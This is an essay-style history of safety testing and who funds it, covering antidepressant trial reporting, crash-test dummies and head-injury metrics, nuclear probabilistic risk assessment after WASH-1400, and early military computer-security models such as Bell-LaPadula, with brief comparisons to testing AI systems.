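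*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four drugs that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. It covered 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals had reported all 15 accurately.

| | 12 older antidepressants | 4 newer antidepressants |
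|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported accurately | 11 percent | 47 percent |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

(The 11 percent is 4 trials out of 37, because the later study classified the older trials slightly differently.)

The exaggeration had halved, and the team found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. The results are encouraging, but they rest on 15 failed trials of one class of drug, and the newest drug studied was approved in 2013. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement anyway.

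Companies also still had ways to make a failure look like a success. In two trials of desvenlafaxine, one of the newer drugs, the FDA found no significant benefit. The published paper reported a significant benefit after combining the trials and changing how it accounted for patients who had dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the original method, the benefit was still not significant, so the result depended on the change in method. The paper gave the separate results for each trial on the fifth page of its results section.

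The FDA could recognise such changes because it had received each trial's plan before the trial began. Anyone can make the same check when a company publishes its plan, as many companies now do. Of the 409 prominent industry-funded trials from 2019 to 2022, 359 had full plans available, but only 5 counted as having data available to others. Enforcement of the 2007 law has also been weak. By the time of the 2022 study, companies and other sponsors had incurred more than $5 billion in potential fines for failing to report results, and the government had not collected them.

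## Car crash tests and the measurement of injury

Carmakers use dummies in crash tests because a crash might kill a human volunteer. Instruments in the dummies record the forces on the head, chest and legs, but the readings mean little unless someone knows how much force a living person can survive. American researchers had worked on that question for nearly thirty years before the first federal safety standards for cars took effect in 1968.

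### Finding the limits of the body

In 1917 Hugh DeHaven, an American training to fly with the Royal Flying Corps in Canada, survived a mid-air collision and a 500-foot fall, but the pointed buckle of his safety belt ruptured his liver. According to *Safety in accidents*, a history of his work in the journal Technology and Culture, he became convinced in hospital that better engineering would have prevented his worst injuries.

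DeHaven later looked for evidence in falls. He collected cases of people who had fallen 50 to 150 feet and lived, and he estimated how sharply they had stopped from the dents they left where they landed:

average deceleration in g = height of the fall / depth of the dent

Someone who falls 60 feet and makes a dent 4 inches deep decelerates at about 180 g. In 1942 DeHaven reported that the body could briefly withstand about 200 g if the force acted across it, as when a person lands flat on his back. If people could survive that, many who died in much gentler crashes were probably killed by what they hit.

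That year he started a project at Cornell University's medical college to study injuries in aircraft accidents, with support from federal agencies and from military and civilian aviation. Funding shrank as the war ended. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*, a colleague then proposed an independent non-profit body to house the research, free from pressure from manufacturers and airlines.

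Cornell began a similar project on cars in 1953, on a small federal budget. Police and doctors sent in records of wrecks and injuries, and the researchers found that people thrown out of a car were far more likely to die than people who stayed inside. This was a strong argument for better door latches and seat belts. Private funding followed, with Ford and Chrysler contributing to the project and the insurer Liberty Mutual paying for an experimental safety car that Cornell's researchers built in 1956 (Ithacating, *The Cornell Safety Car*, 2014).

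Accident records show which parts of a car injure people, but not how much force it takes. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested this on himself from 1947 by riding rocket sleds that stopped abruptly at the end of a track. On his last ride, in December 1954, he went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 21 g with a peak of about 46 g. He temporarily lost his sight. Many doctors had believed that 18 g would kill a pilot. The Air Force paid for the sleds because it needed to design seats and harnesses. Stapp justified studying cars as well by pointing out how many airmen died on the roads. From 1955 he held an annual conference where carmakers' engineers met university researchers.

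Stapp wore a harness, so his rides couldn't show what happens when an unbelted driver's head hits the windscreen. Elisha Gurdjian, a neurosurgeon, and Herbert Lissner, an engineer, had been studying blows to the head at Wayne State University in Detroit since 1939. Hour Detroit's *Body Business* describes how they dropped a steel ball from a window twelve storeys up onto a human skull. A corpse can't show signs of concussion, so they measured the acceleration that cracked its skull and used that to infer when concussion begins, according to *Herbert Lissner* on ETHW, an online history of engineering. Their work led in 1960 to the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, which shows that a head can survive a very high acceleration for a few thousandths of a second, but only a much lower one for longer.

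Ford helped with this research long before any law required it. During the Second World War, Gurdjian and Lissner borrowed the company's equipment at night and returned it in the morning. By 1962 Ford was working with them and two colleagues to study how much force the body tolerates in car accidents (Juliar, *Measure Human Endurance*, 1962). Federal money became more important as car safety became a national concern. In 1968 the National Institutes of Health started a project to model head injuries, which *Injury Biomechanics at The University of Michigan* treats as the start of that university's work in the field.

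Carmakers could probably have paid for most of this research themselves, since experiments such as dropping weights on skulls cost little by the industry's standards. But DeHaven and Stapp began by studying aircraft, and the government had its own reasons to want the results. It also seems unlikely that a car company would have let an employee ride Stapp's sled.

### From a curve to a number

Engineers at the car companies turned the Wayne State curve into a formula. In 1966 Charles Gadd of General Motors (GM) proposed a score based on acceleration raised to the power 2.5, because that exponent roughly matched how tolerance falls as a blow lasts longer. John Versace of Ford criticised the way Gadd had applied this to real crashes, in which acceleration changes from moment to moment, and proposed working from an average. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which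 regulates car safety, adopted a measure along these lines, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = the largest value, over any time window, of (average acceleration in g)^2.5 × (length of the window in seconds)

If a dummy's head undergoes a constant 60 g, the score depends on how long this lasts:

for 15 milliseconds, 60^2.5 × 0.015 = 418

for 36 milliseconds, 60^2.5 × 0.036 = 1,004

Doubling the duration doubles the score, but doubling the acceleration multiplies it by almost six. Designers can therefore lower the score a lot by letting the head travel further as it stops. A head that slows evenly from 30 miles per hour to rest in 10 centimetres undergoes about 92 g for 15 milliseconds and scores about 1,200. If padding or an airbag extends that distance to 20 centimetres, the head undergoes about 46 g for 30 milliseconds and scores about 420.

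The legal limit was at first 1,000, and the window could be any length. In 1986 NHTSA capped the window at 36 milliseconds, since a long, mild deceleration could produce a high score without much danger. In 2000 it cut the window to 15 milliseconds for new cars and lowered the limit for adult dummies to 700. The newer version is stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. A head decelerating at 60 g for 36 milliseconds narrowly fails the 1986 version but passes the newer one with a score of 418, because only 15 milliseconds count. A sharper blow of 80 g for 15 milliseconds scores 859, which passes the 1986 version but fails the newer one.

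The HIC formula leaves out rotation. In 1943 the Oxford physicist A. H. S. Holbourn argued that twisting does much of the damage in head injuries, because brain tissue resists compression but shears easily. A glancing blow that spins the head without moving it far can injure the brain and still get a low HIC score. NHTSA researchers published a measure of rotational injury in 2013, but the binding limit for frontal crashes still uses HIC. The formula also ignores the direction of the blow and the person's age, even though the curve behind it came largely from blows to the foreheads of a few corpses. HIC is a better guide to skull fracture than to the brain injuries that Gurdjian and Lissner had hoped to predict.

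### A dummy too vague for a binding rule

Congress passed a car safety law in 1966, and NHTSA soon wanted to go beyond seat belts. Only 20 to 30 percent of people wore lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent wore a shoulder belt as well. In 1971 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to phase in, by August 1975, protection that worked without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. To comply, a car had to keep the forces on its dummies within set limits in several crash tests, including one into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour.

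Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers challenged the order in court. In *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. Department of Transportation et al* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NHTSA could require technology that carmakers had not yet perfected. But the law also said that standards must be "objective", and two of the three judges decided that the dummy was not.

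The judges defined an "objective" test as one that was reliable and whose verdict came from instruments rather than opinion. NHTSA had adopted a dummy specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The specification also allowed wide variation in the chest and gave no precise instructions for building the head that held the instruments. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash the same model of car, and disagree about whether the car was legal.

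The engineers who had written the specification agreed that it was too loose. Their committee had intended it for research and said it could serve only as a guide. NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete but called it the best available, and promised not to penalise a carmaker if a difference between dummies explained a failed test. The Sixth Circuit was not persuaded, because NHTSA officials would have had to judge for themselves what had caused the failure.

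Judge William Miller dissented. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that Congress had not made the government solely responsible for perfecting the test. In his view, the carmakers could develop the test along with the airbag. He warned that the decision would indefinitely postpone a promising safety device.

The majority answered that a company can't design a device to pass a test that doesn't yet exist in usable form. This seems right for a rule backed by penalties, though it also meant that a poor test could delay a good device. The judges expressly declined to decide whether the dummy poorly predicted what happens to people, so the ruling required the test to be reliable but left open whether it was valid. Another federal appeals court later noted, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, that the airbag rule had failed in Congress as well as in the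 courts. Carmakers did not have to put airbags in every new car until the late 1990s, and politics caused much more of that delay than the dummy did.

### GM supplies the instrument

GM had not joined the lawsuit, and it had sent NHTSA a list of changes it thought would make the dummy consistent. In 1972 it combined and improved parts of existing dummies to build the Hybrid II, which NHTSA adopted in 1973. The Hybrid II gave repeatable results, but its neck and chest were not very lifelike.

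NHTSA then gave GM a contract to develop a better dummy. GM refined the design further and finished the Hybrid III in 1976. Its engineers shaped the neck and chest to respond like those of volunteers and corpses in earlier experiments, many of them at Wayne State. After GM petitioned for the change, NHTSA allowed carmakers to use the new dummy in 1986 and required it from 1997.

Federal rules define these dummies by detailed drawings and by checks that any laboratory can perform. For the Hybrid III, technicians drop the head about 15 inches onto a steel plate, and the instruments inside must read between 225 and 275 g. They test the neck on a swinging pendulum and the chest with a heavy impactor. These checks address the three defects the court had identified.

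NHTSA took its crash-test dummy from GM, the largest company it regulated. GM could not easily rig the dummy, because its drawings and calibration limits were public and GM's rivals and the government used it too. Carmakers also certify their own cars, but NHTSA buys some from dealers and crashes them to check. The remaining weaknesses were in what the dummy represented. The standard Hybrid III is an average-sized man, and for years regulators used no other size to test frontal protection for adults.

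If Arrow is right, a firm will hesitate to develop a method that its rivals can use for free, but GM had a good reason to do it anyway. Once the law made crash test results binding, a private dummy did little to prove compliance, and GM stood to gain from a shared one that would produce the same results in its own laboratory and the government's. AI companies might have a similar reason to share their test methods if failing a test had legal consequences.

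### What the official estimates count

NHTSA has estimated how many lives car safety technology has saved. As Kahane explains in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, the agency first evaluates each technology, typically by comparing deaths in cars built just before and just after it was introduced. It then uses a statistical model to apply the results to the national record of fatal crashes. For example, if a device cuts the risk of death by 20 percent and 80 people die in cars that have it, then 100 would have died without it.

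NHTSA used this method to estimate that safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer figure of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019, and credits all of them to the agency's standards.

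NHTSA's own analysts are more careful. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates equipment that carmakers adopted voluntarily from equipment they added because of a standard. It attributes 63 percent of the monetary value of the deaths, injuries and damage avoided to the standards and 37 percent to voluntary adoption.

The split depends on an assumption about what carmakers would have done without the standard. The analysts took the share of cars that already had a technology just before NHTSA proposed a rule, and assumed that this share would never have grown. If 30 percent of cars had it then and all of them have it later, the analysts credit the standard with the other 70 percent. Some of those cars would surely have got it anyway, so 63 percent is probably too high. But the analysts point out that some early voluntary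 equipment may not have met the final standard. In that case they credited carmakers with improvements that the rule brought about, which would push the figure down.

None of these figures measures what the research contributed. A seat belt that saved someone in 2019 may have depended on a designer's invention, tests of what a restrained body can take, a rule that put the belt in the car and a state law that persuaded the driver to wear it. Without any one of these, that person might have died, so we can't sensibly assign each a percentage of the credit. The order of events is more informative. Cornell's researchers were publishing findings about ejection in the mid-1950s, and carmakers responded with better latches and optional belts, but most drivers had no shoulder belt until federal rules required one in new cars. The research gave regulators something definite to require, but it had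 not been enough on its own to get shoulder belts into most cars.

### A crash that federal testers missed

NHTSA also rates cars for buyers. Since 1978 it has crashed new models head-on into a barrier across their full width. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, started its own programme in 1995 with a test in which 40 percent of the car's front hits the barrier.

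By the late 2000s most new cars did well in both tests, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS researchers investigated crashes that had killed or badly injured people in cars rated good on the institute's own test. In many of these crashes, only the outer edge of the car's front had hit the tree, pole or other car. The main beams that absorb a crash sit further in, so the impact missed them and pushed the wheel back towards the driver's feet.

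In 2012 IIHS introduced a test that reproduces crashes involving only a small part of a car's front. In the test, 25 percent of the front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable, and eight marginal or poor. At the time, nearly every new car performed well in the federal frontal test. The older tests were accurate for the crashes they imitated, but designers had learned to pass them, and the scores no longer gave a useful warning about other crashes.

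Designers adapted to the new test as well. Some strengthened only the driver's side, the side IIHS had tested, so in 2017 the institute added a passenger-side test.

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated what these ratings achieved. They compared death rates in cars rated good with those in lower-rated cars, and then asked how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had never risen:

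lives saved in a year = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year, E is the reduction in risk in a car rated good, G is the share of cars with that rating, and G₀ is that share at the start. With 1,000 deaths, a 20 percent reduction in risk and a rise in the share of good cars from zero to half, the ratings saved about 111 lives.

Their total for 1999 to 2024 is 48,352. The driver's-side small-overlap test accounts for about 3,600 of these, partly because it is recent and partly because it makes less difference to survival than the side-impact test. An earlier IIHS study, which adjusted for more differences between drivers and cars, found that drivers of cars rated good in the small-overlap test were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

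IIHS was assessing its own programme, and the total is generous. It assumes that the share of good cars would have stayed the same without the ratings, and it does not adjust for drivers' ages or the weight of their cars. Schumacher and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of federal rules on side airbags and stability control, but some of the remaining improvement probably came from federal tests too. They also calculate a benefit of almost $900 for every dollar insurers contributed. The costs in that calculation include the insurers' $600 million but not what car buyers paid for stronger cars.

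Even a much smaller benefit would show that a private body can find and correct a flaw in existing safety tests, including its own. Like the boiler insurers, car insurers had a financial reason to look for such flaws. They also relied heavily on earlier work that others had paid for. IIHS put a Hybrid III dummy in the driver's seat, and its researchers counted deaths using NHTSA's national census of fatal crashes.

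## Nuclear reactors and accidents too rare to observe

Car insurers found the gap in their crash tests by studying crashes that had killed people. In the 1960s, engineers who wanted to know how safe nuclear power stations were had almost no comparable accidents to study. A reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its uranium fuel melts, and no water-cooled commercial reactor in the United States had suffered a melted core. But that record was short. A few hundred reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a melted core would be unsurprising whether cores melted once in 10,000 reactor-years or once in a million. In a country with 1,000 reactors, that is the difference between a melted core every ten years and one every thousand years.

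In 1950, experts advising the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were worried about the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a demonstration that the chance of disaster was only one in a million would have satisfied them. General Electric (GE) ran Hanford for the government, and in 1953 its head of statistics there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. GE would measure how often each one happened and combine the results to estimate the chance of disaster. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator, this failed within eight months because GE's staff could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

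The AEC did no better. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst accident at a power reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. It polled experts on how likely this was and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year, though some of the experts refused to give a number. In the mid-1960s it commissioned new estimates. One contractor's figures allowed for as many as two major accidents a year among 1,000 reactors. Under a second method, the most pessimistic figure implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs would have had about one. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the estimates were useless, and the agency did not release the new study.

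### Fault trees and event trees

In 1962 Bell Laboratories devised a better method, the fault tree, to analyse American ballistic missiles. An analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of a reactor's emergency cooling, and works backwards through everything that could cause it.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose emergency cooling needs electricity and at least one of two pumps. Each pump fails once in every 20 times the reactor needs it, and the electricity fails 3 times in 400. The cooling fails if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. It also fails if the electricity does, so the analyst adds that probability:

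(1/20 × 1/20) + 3/400 = 4/400 = 1/100

(This very slightly overstates the total, because the pumps and the electricity could fail on the same occasion.)

An event tree runs forwards. It starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe that drains the reactor's cooling water, and branches according to whether each safety system works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and emergency cooling fails once in 100 demands, the yearly chance of damage to the core is

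1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

or once in 100,000 reactor-years. Nobody has to wait that long to find out, because pumps and power supplies fail often enough for engineers to count.

The multiplication is correct only if the broken pipe and the cooling failure have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that one pipe break in ten happens in an earthquake that also wrecks the emergency cooling. The calculation then has two parts:

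ordinary breaks: 0.9/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.9 in 100,000

earthquakes: 0.1/1,000 × 1 = 10 in 100,000

Together they damage the core about once in 9,000 reactor-years, eleven times the rate in the first answer, even though pipes break no more often. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It can also make a backup useless, as in Bartel's example of two pumps that both fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

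Estimates that neglect common causes can be far too low. From 1969, American experts argued about how often a reactor would fail to shut down when something routine went wrong. GE, which sold reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates of between one in 100 and one in 10,000, at least 40 billion times higher. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called GE's figure "nonsense". A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

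### The emergency-cooling dispute

Congress had made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The two jobs seemed compatible as long as everyone believed that the containment, the strong building around a reactor, would hold in any accident. But in 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that the core of a large new reactor might melt through the containment. Some of them wanted sturdier containment, but the AEC chose to rely on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting, and it moved research money from studying molten cores to testing emergency cooling. An industry association said that research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

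In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's laboratory in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor, which had electric heaters in place of uranium. They drained the model and then injected emergency water, but steam kept the water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. The AEC objected, with some justification, that the model differed too much from a full-sized reactor to prove anything about one. But nobody had tested a full-sized reactor either. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that allowed the metal tubes holding the fuel to reach 2,300°F in an accident, and it continued licensing reactors.

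Several of the government's own researchers doubted that the rules were strict enough, especially at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Public hearings on the rules ran from January 1972 into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, cross-examined the agency's witnesses, and Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified that many of his colleagues shared his doubts. Wellock notes that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it. Meanwhile, Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, was shifting money from the safety of existing reactors to a new type, the breeder. Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's longtime director, had pressed for more attention to safety. He lost his post in 1973 and later blamed this partly on his views about safety.

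Because of the hearings, the final rules lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and required more cautious calculations. The hearings also damaged the AEC. Even members of the congressional committee that had long protected it began to talk of breaking it up, and Congress did so in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

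### What the Reactor Safety Study found

In 1972, with the hearings under way, the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new study of accident risk. According to Wellock, the agency's general manager hoped the study would bury the alarming estimate of 1957. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, did not want Rasmussen to calculate consequences until he had convincing probabilities, and joked that he would be against the study if it showed even one death. Ramey gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had done little fault-tree work by then, roughly estimated the chance of a serious accident at one in a million. Four months later, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

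The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team drew event trees for thousands of possible accidents at two reactors and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They then calculated the harm from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

The Reactor Safety Study concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, 50 times as often as the AEC's customary estimate of one in a million. The hearings had mostly concerned the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures were more dangerous.

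The study was more reassuring about consequences, estimating that a typical core meltdown would probably kill nobody outside the plant. Among 100 reactors, an accident that killed 1,000 people or more would happen about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many Americans. Rasmussen's team thought their accident probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

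Ramey had been attracted by the study's public relations potential, and he added the comparison between nuclear accidents and other dangers. That comparison became the executive summary, the part that most people read. The director of the AEC's regulators wrote to Rasmussen about the draft, saying they were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low, though they thought some of the calculations of harm were optimistic (Muntzing, in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*).

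### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. In response, the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. They published their findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

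The reviewers judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they thought the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its probabilities. Rasmussen's team had too little data on many kinds of failure, had not dealt adequately with failures that share a common cause, and had sometimes used the wrong statistics. The reviewers could not tell whether the true risk was higher or lower than the estimate. An interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, and he agreed.

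One of the errors they found concerned a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and knocked out several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of the eleven valves that kept the pressure down failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how likely it was that those four would have failed sooner, when the reactor was producing more heat. They assumed that the valves failed at random, after 5.5 hours on average, which gave

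1 − e^(−5.5/5.5) = 63 percent

In fact, the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and stopped working when it was empty. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one full tank would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it, and said part of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality". By 1978 these people worked for an agency that had no duty to promote nuclear power, but their habits had changed more slowly than their official duties after the AEC was split up.

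The NRC accepted the criticism. In a policy statement its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979 (Hendrie 1979), the agency withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method.

The power companies had a different complaint, and their research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), paid a contractor for an analysis. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* also found that the error ranges were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but that the central estimate was most likely 12 times too high. This result suited the industry, but it may have been at least partly right. A 1990 NRC study of five plants, which drew on 15 more years of data, found them safer than Rasmussen's team had.

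### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied water to carry away the reactor's heat stopped, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from helping. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed, so the operators did not realise the reactor was losing cooling water, and they shut off pumps they needed.

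Much of what happened at Three Mile Island supported WASH-1400. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, a combination that WASH-1400 had identified as a major danger when most safety work still concentrated on large pipe breaks. The report had also predicted that most core meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant, and the containment at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all of the radioactivity.

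But the study contained no sequence like this one, in which operators misread the situation and turned off equipment that was working. It had also analysed reactors of a different design. The timing was awkward too. According to Lewis and colleagues, the largest American reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years by 1978. At one melted core per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having one in that time was

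300 / 20,000 = 1.5 percent

Such an early accident fits the reviewers' wide uncertainty better than the study's narrow one, although a single accident can't prove an estimate wrong and only part of this core melted.

Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulatory groups were still giving too little attention to small leaks and human error. The government had spent $4 million on research to identify the main sources of risk but had made little use of the findings.

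### Testing a real reactor and adopting the method

The government eventually tested emergency cooling on a working reactor at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,000 in a large power station. In December 1978, its operators simulated the rupture of a large pipe while the reactor was running. The emergency water reached the fuel, which stayed far below the temperature limit in the licensing rules. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators simulated small leaks. The tests continued until 1985, with several other countries sharing the cost in the later years. The results suggested that the AEC had been right that emergency cooling would work, but it had licensed dozens of reactors without this evidence.

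The study's method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, gradually became part of regulation. WASH-1400 had identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, and in 1988 the NRC made a rule about it. When the NRC drafted its new study of five plants in 1989, it commissioned a peer review. Lewis and colleagues had found the peer review of WASH-1400 badly lacking. In 1995 the NRC endorsed the method for all regulatory matters, as far as the data allowed, and in 1998 and 2004 it issued guides on how to use it. The older rules stayed in force.

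Shared causes remained the hardest part. Lewis and colleagues had listed floods and tsunamis among the events that could disable many systems at once. At Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, emergency power came on after an earthquake, as designed. Then a tsunami knocked it out, and three cores melted.

### When the funder wants the technology to succeed

Without public money, industry would probably still have produced some form of risk assessment. Private engineers made important contributions. Bell Laboratories devised fault trees, though for a military programme, and in the late 1960s GE argued that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. EPRI later paid for computer codes, methods and training for power company staff. But nuclear insurers lacked the steady supply of accidents that boiler and car insurers had learned from. Congress had also limited what the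 industry would have to pay after a catastrophe, which gave insurers less reason to investigate one. GE's estimate of one in 400 trillion is a reason not to leave the calculation to companies that sell reactors, and it is hard to see why industry would have published an estimate as unwelcome as one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years. Industry would have been even less likely to fund LOFT, since it was costly and every reactor maker could have used the results.

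This supports the view that public money can produce safety research that a market would not, but it is strong evidence against the assumption that public money makes research independent. The AEC paid for the cooling tests, licensed reactors despite the results, and left the doubters at its own laboratory to make their case at a hostile hearing. It chose an outside professor to direct the risk study, but a commissioner who wanted to promote nuclear power shaped the part that the public would read. The engineering analysis was better than that part, because Rasmussen's team reported a much higher chance of a core meltdown than the AEC had hoped for.

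People outside the agency did the most to correct the study. Critics cross-examined the agency's witnesses, a congressman demanded a review, and the reviewers included people who had already attacked the study. None of them had to pay for the research, but they needed access to it and the freedom to publish what they found. The same concern arises today about the US government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Department of Commerce, because the department also promotes the American AI industry.

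## Computer security ratings that buyers did not adopt

A reactor's pumps fail by accident, so engineers can count the failures and estimate how often they will happen. But someone trying to steal secrets from a computer looks for its weakest point, and may need only one design mistake. The US military faced this problem from the 1960s, when time-sharing computers began to serve many people at once. Until then, an agency could lock its computer in a vault and run one job at a time. With time-sharing, people at separate terminals had programs and data in the same memory, and some of them were not allowed to see the others' work.

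The Air Force's Military Airlift Command ran mostly unclassified cargo and passenger flights, with an occasional secret mission. It wanted to plan them all on one computer that staff without security clearance could also use. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the search for such a computer led to a government scheme for rating commercial products. Lipner worked on the Air Force's problem at MITRE, a non-profit research centre, reviewed the rating criteria before publication, and later managed a company's attempt to earn the top rating.

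### A theory of keeping secrets

In October 1967 ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND. The group concluded in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) that existing technology could not protect classified information on a machine that uncleared people also used. An operating system, the software that shares a computer among its programs, was too complex to test under every possible condition.

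Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a doctorate in computer science, thought Ware's group had described the problem well but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned another panel, led by the consultant James Anderson. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson 1972) set out the panel's $8 million research plan. The panel estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it lacked secure shared computers. It also reported that the military's own "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to break into an existing system.

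The panel adopted Schell's idea of a security kernel, a small core program that checks every request to read or write data. Other programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to analyse completely.

Designers also needed an exact definition of what the kernel should enforce. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the first results of MITRE's attempt to write one in mathematical terms, with Air Force money. The model they developed has two main rules:

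no read up: a user may read a file only if his clearance is at least as high as the file's classification

no write down: a program that is reading a file may write only to files classified at least as high

Suppose a planner with a Secret clearance shares a computer with a clerk who has none. Under "no read up", the planner can open the clerk's cargo lists, but the clerk can't open the planner's secret flight plan. Offices already applied this rule to paper documents.

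"No write down" addresses a danger specific to computers. The clerk writes a useful program for sorting cargo lists, and the planner runs it. Because the program has the planner's clearance, it can also open the secret flight plan and copy it into an unclassified file. The clerk can then read the copy without reading up. "No write down" prevents this because the program can't write to an unclassified file while reading a secret one. A member of Anderson's panel introduced the term "Trojan horse" for programs like the clerk's.

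Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a computer starts in a secure state, and every change to that state obeys the rules, it stays secure. An evaluator would only have to check that the kernel obeyed the rules, not imagine every possible attack. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history based partly on interviews, explains why this was harder than it sounded.

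Some programs have to break the rules to do their job. The program that manages a shared printer, for example, handles files at every security level, so designers had to exempt it from the "no write down" rule and show separately that it would not leak anything.

A hostile program can also send a message without writing to a file. Most computers block one user from changing a file while another is reading it. The clerk's program, running with the planner's clearance, can open an unclassified file to signal 1 and leave it closed to signal 0. The clerk keeps trying to change the file and notes when the computer blocks the change. At ten signals a second, a page of 2,000 characters at 8 signals each would take about 27 minutes. Researchers call this a covert channel. They found they could slow these channels but not remove them all without making the computer much worse for everyone.

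### From building secure computers to rating them

The Air Force, ARPA and the manufacturer Honeywell began to rebuild Multics, an advanced time-sharing system, around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. Headquarters never fully funded the project, and it ended in 1976. ARPA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American communications, kept funding research and prototypes.

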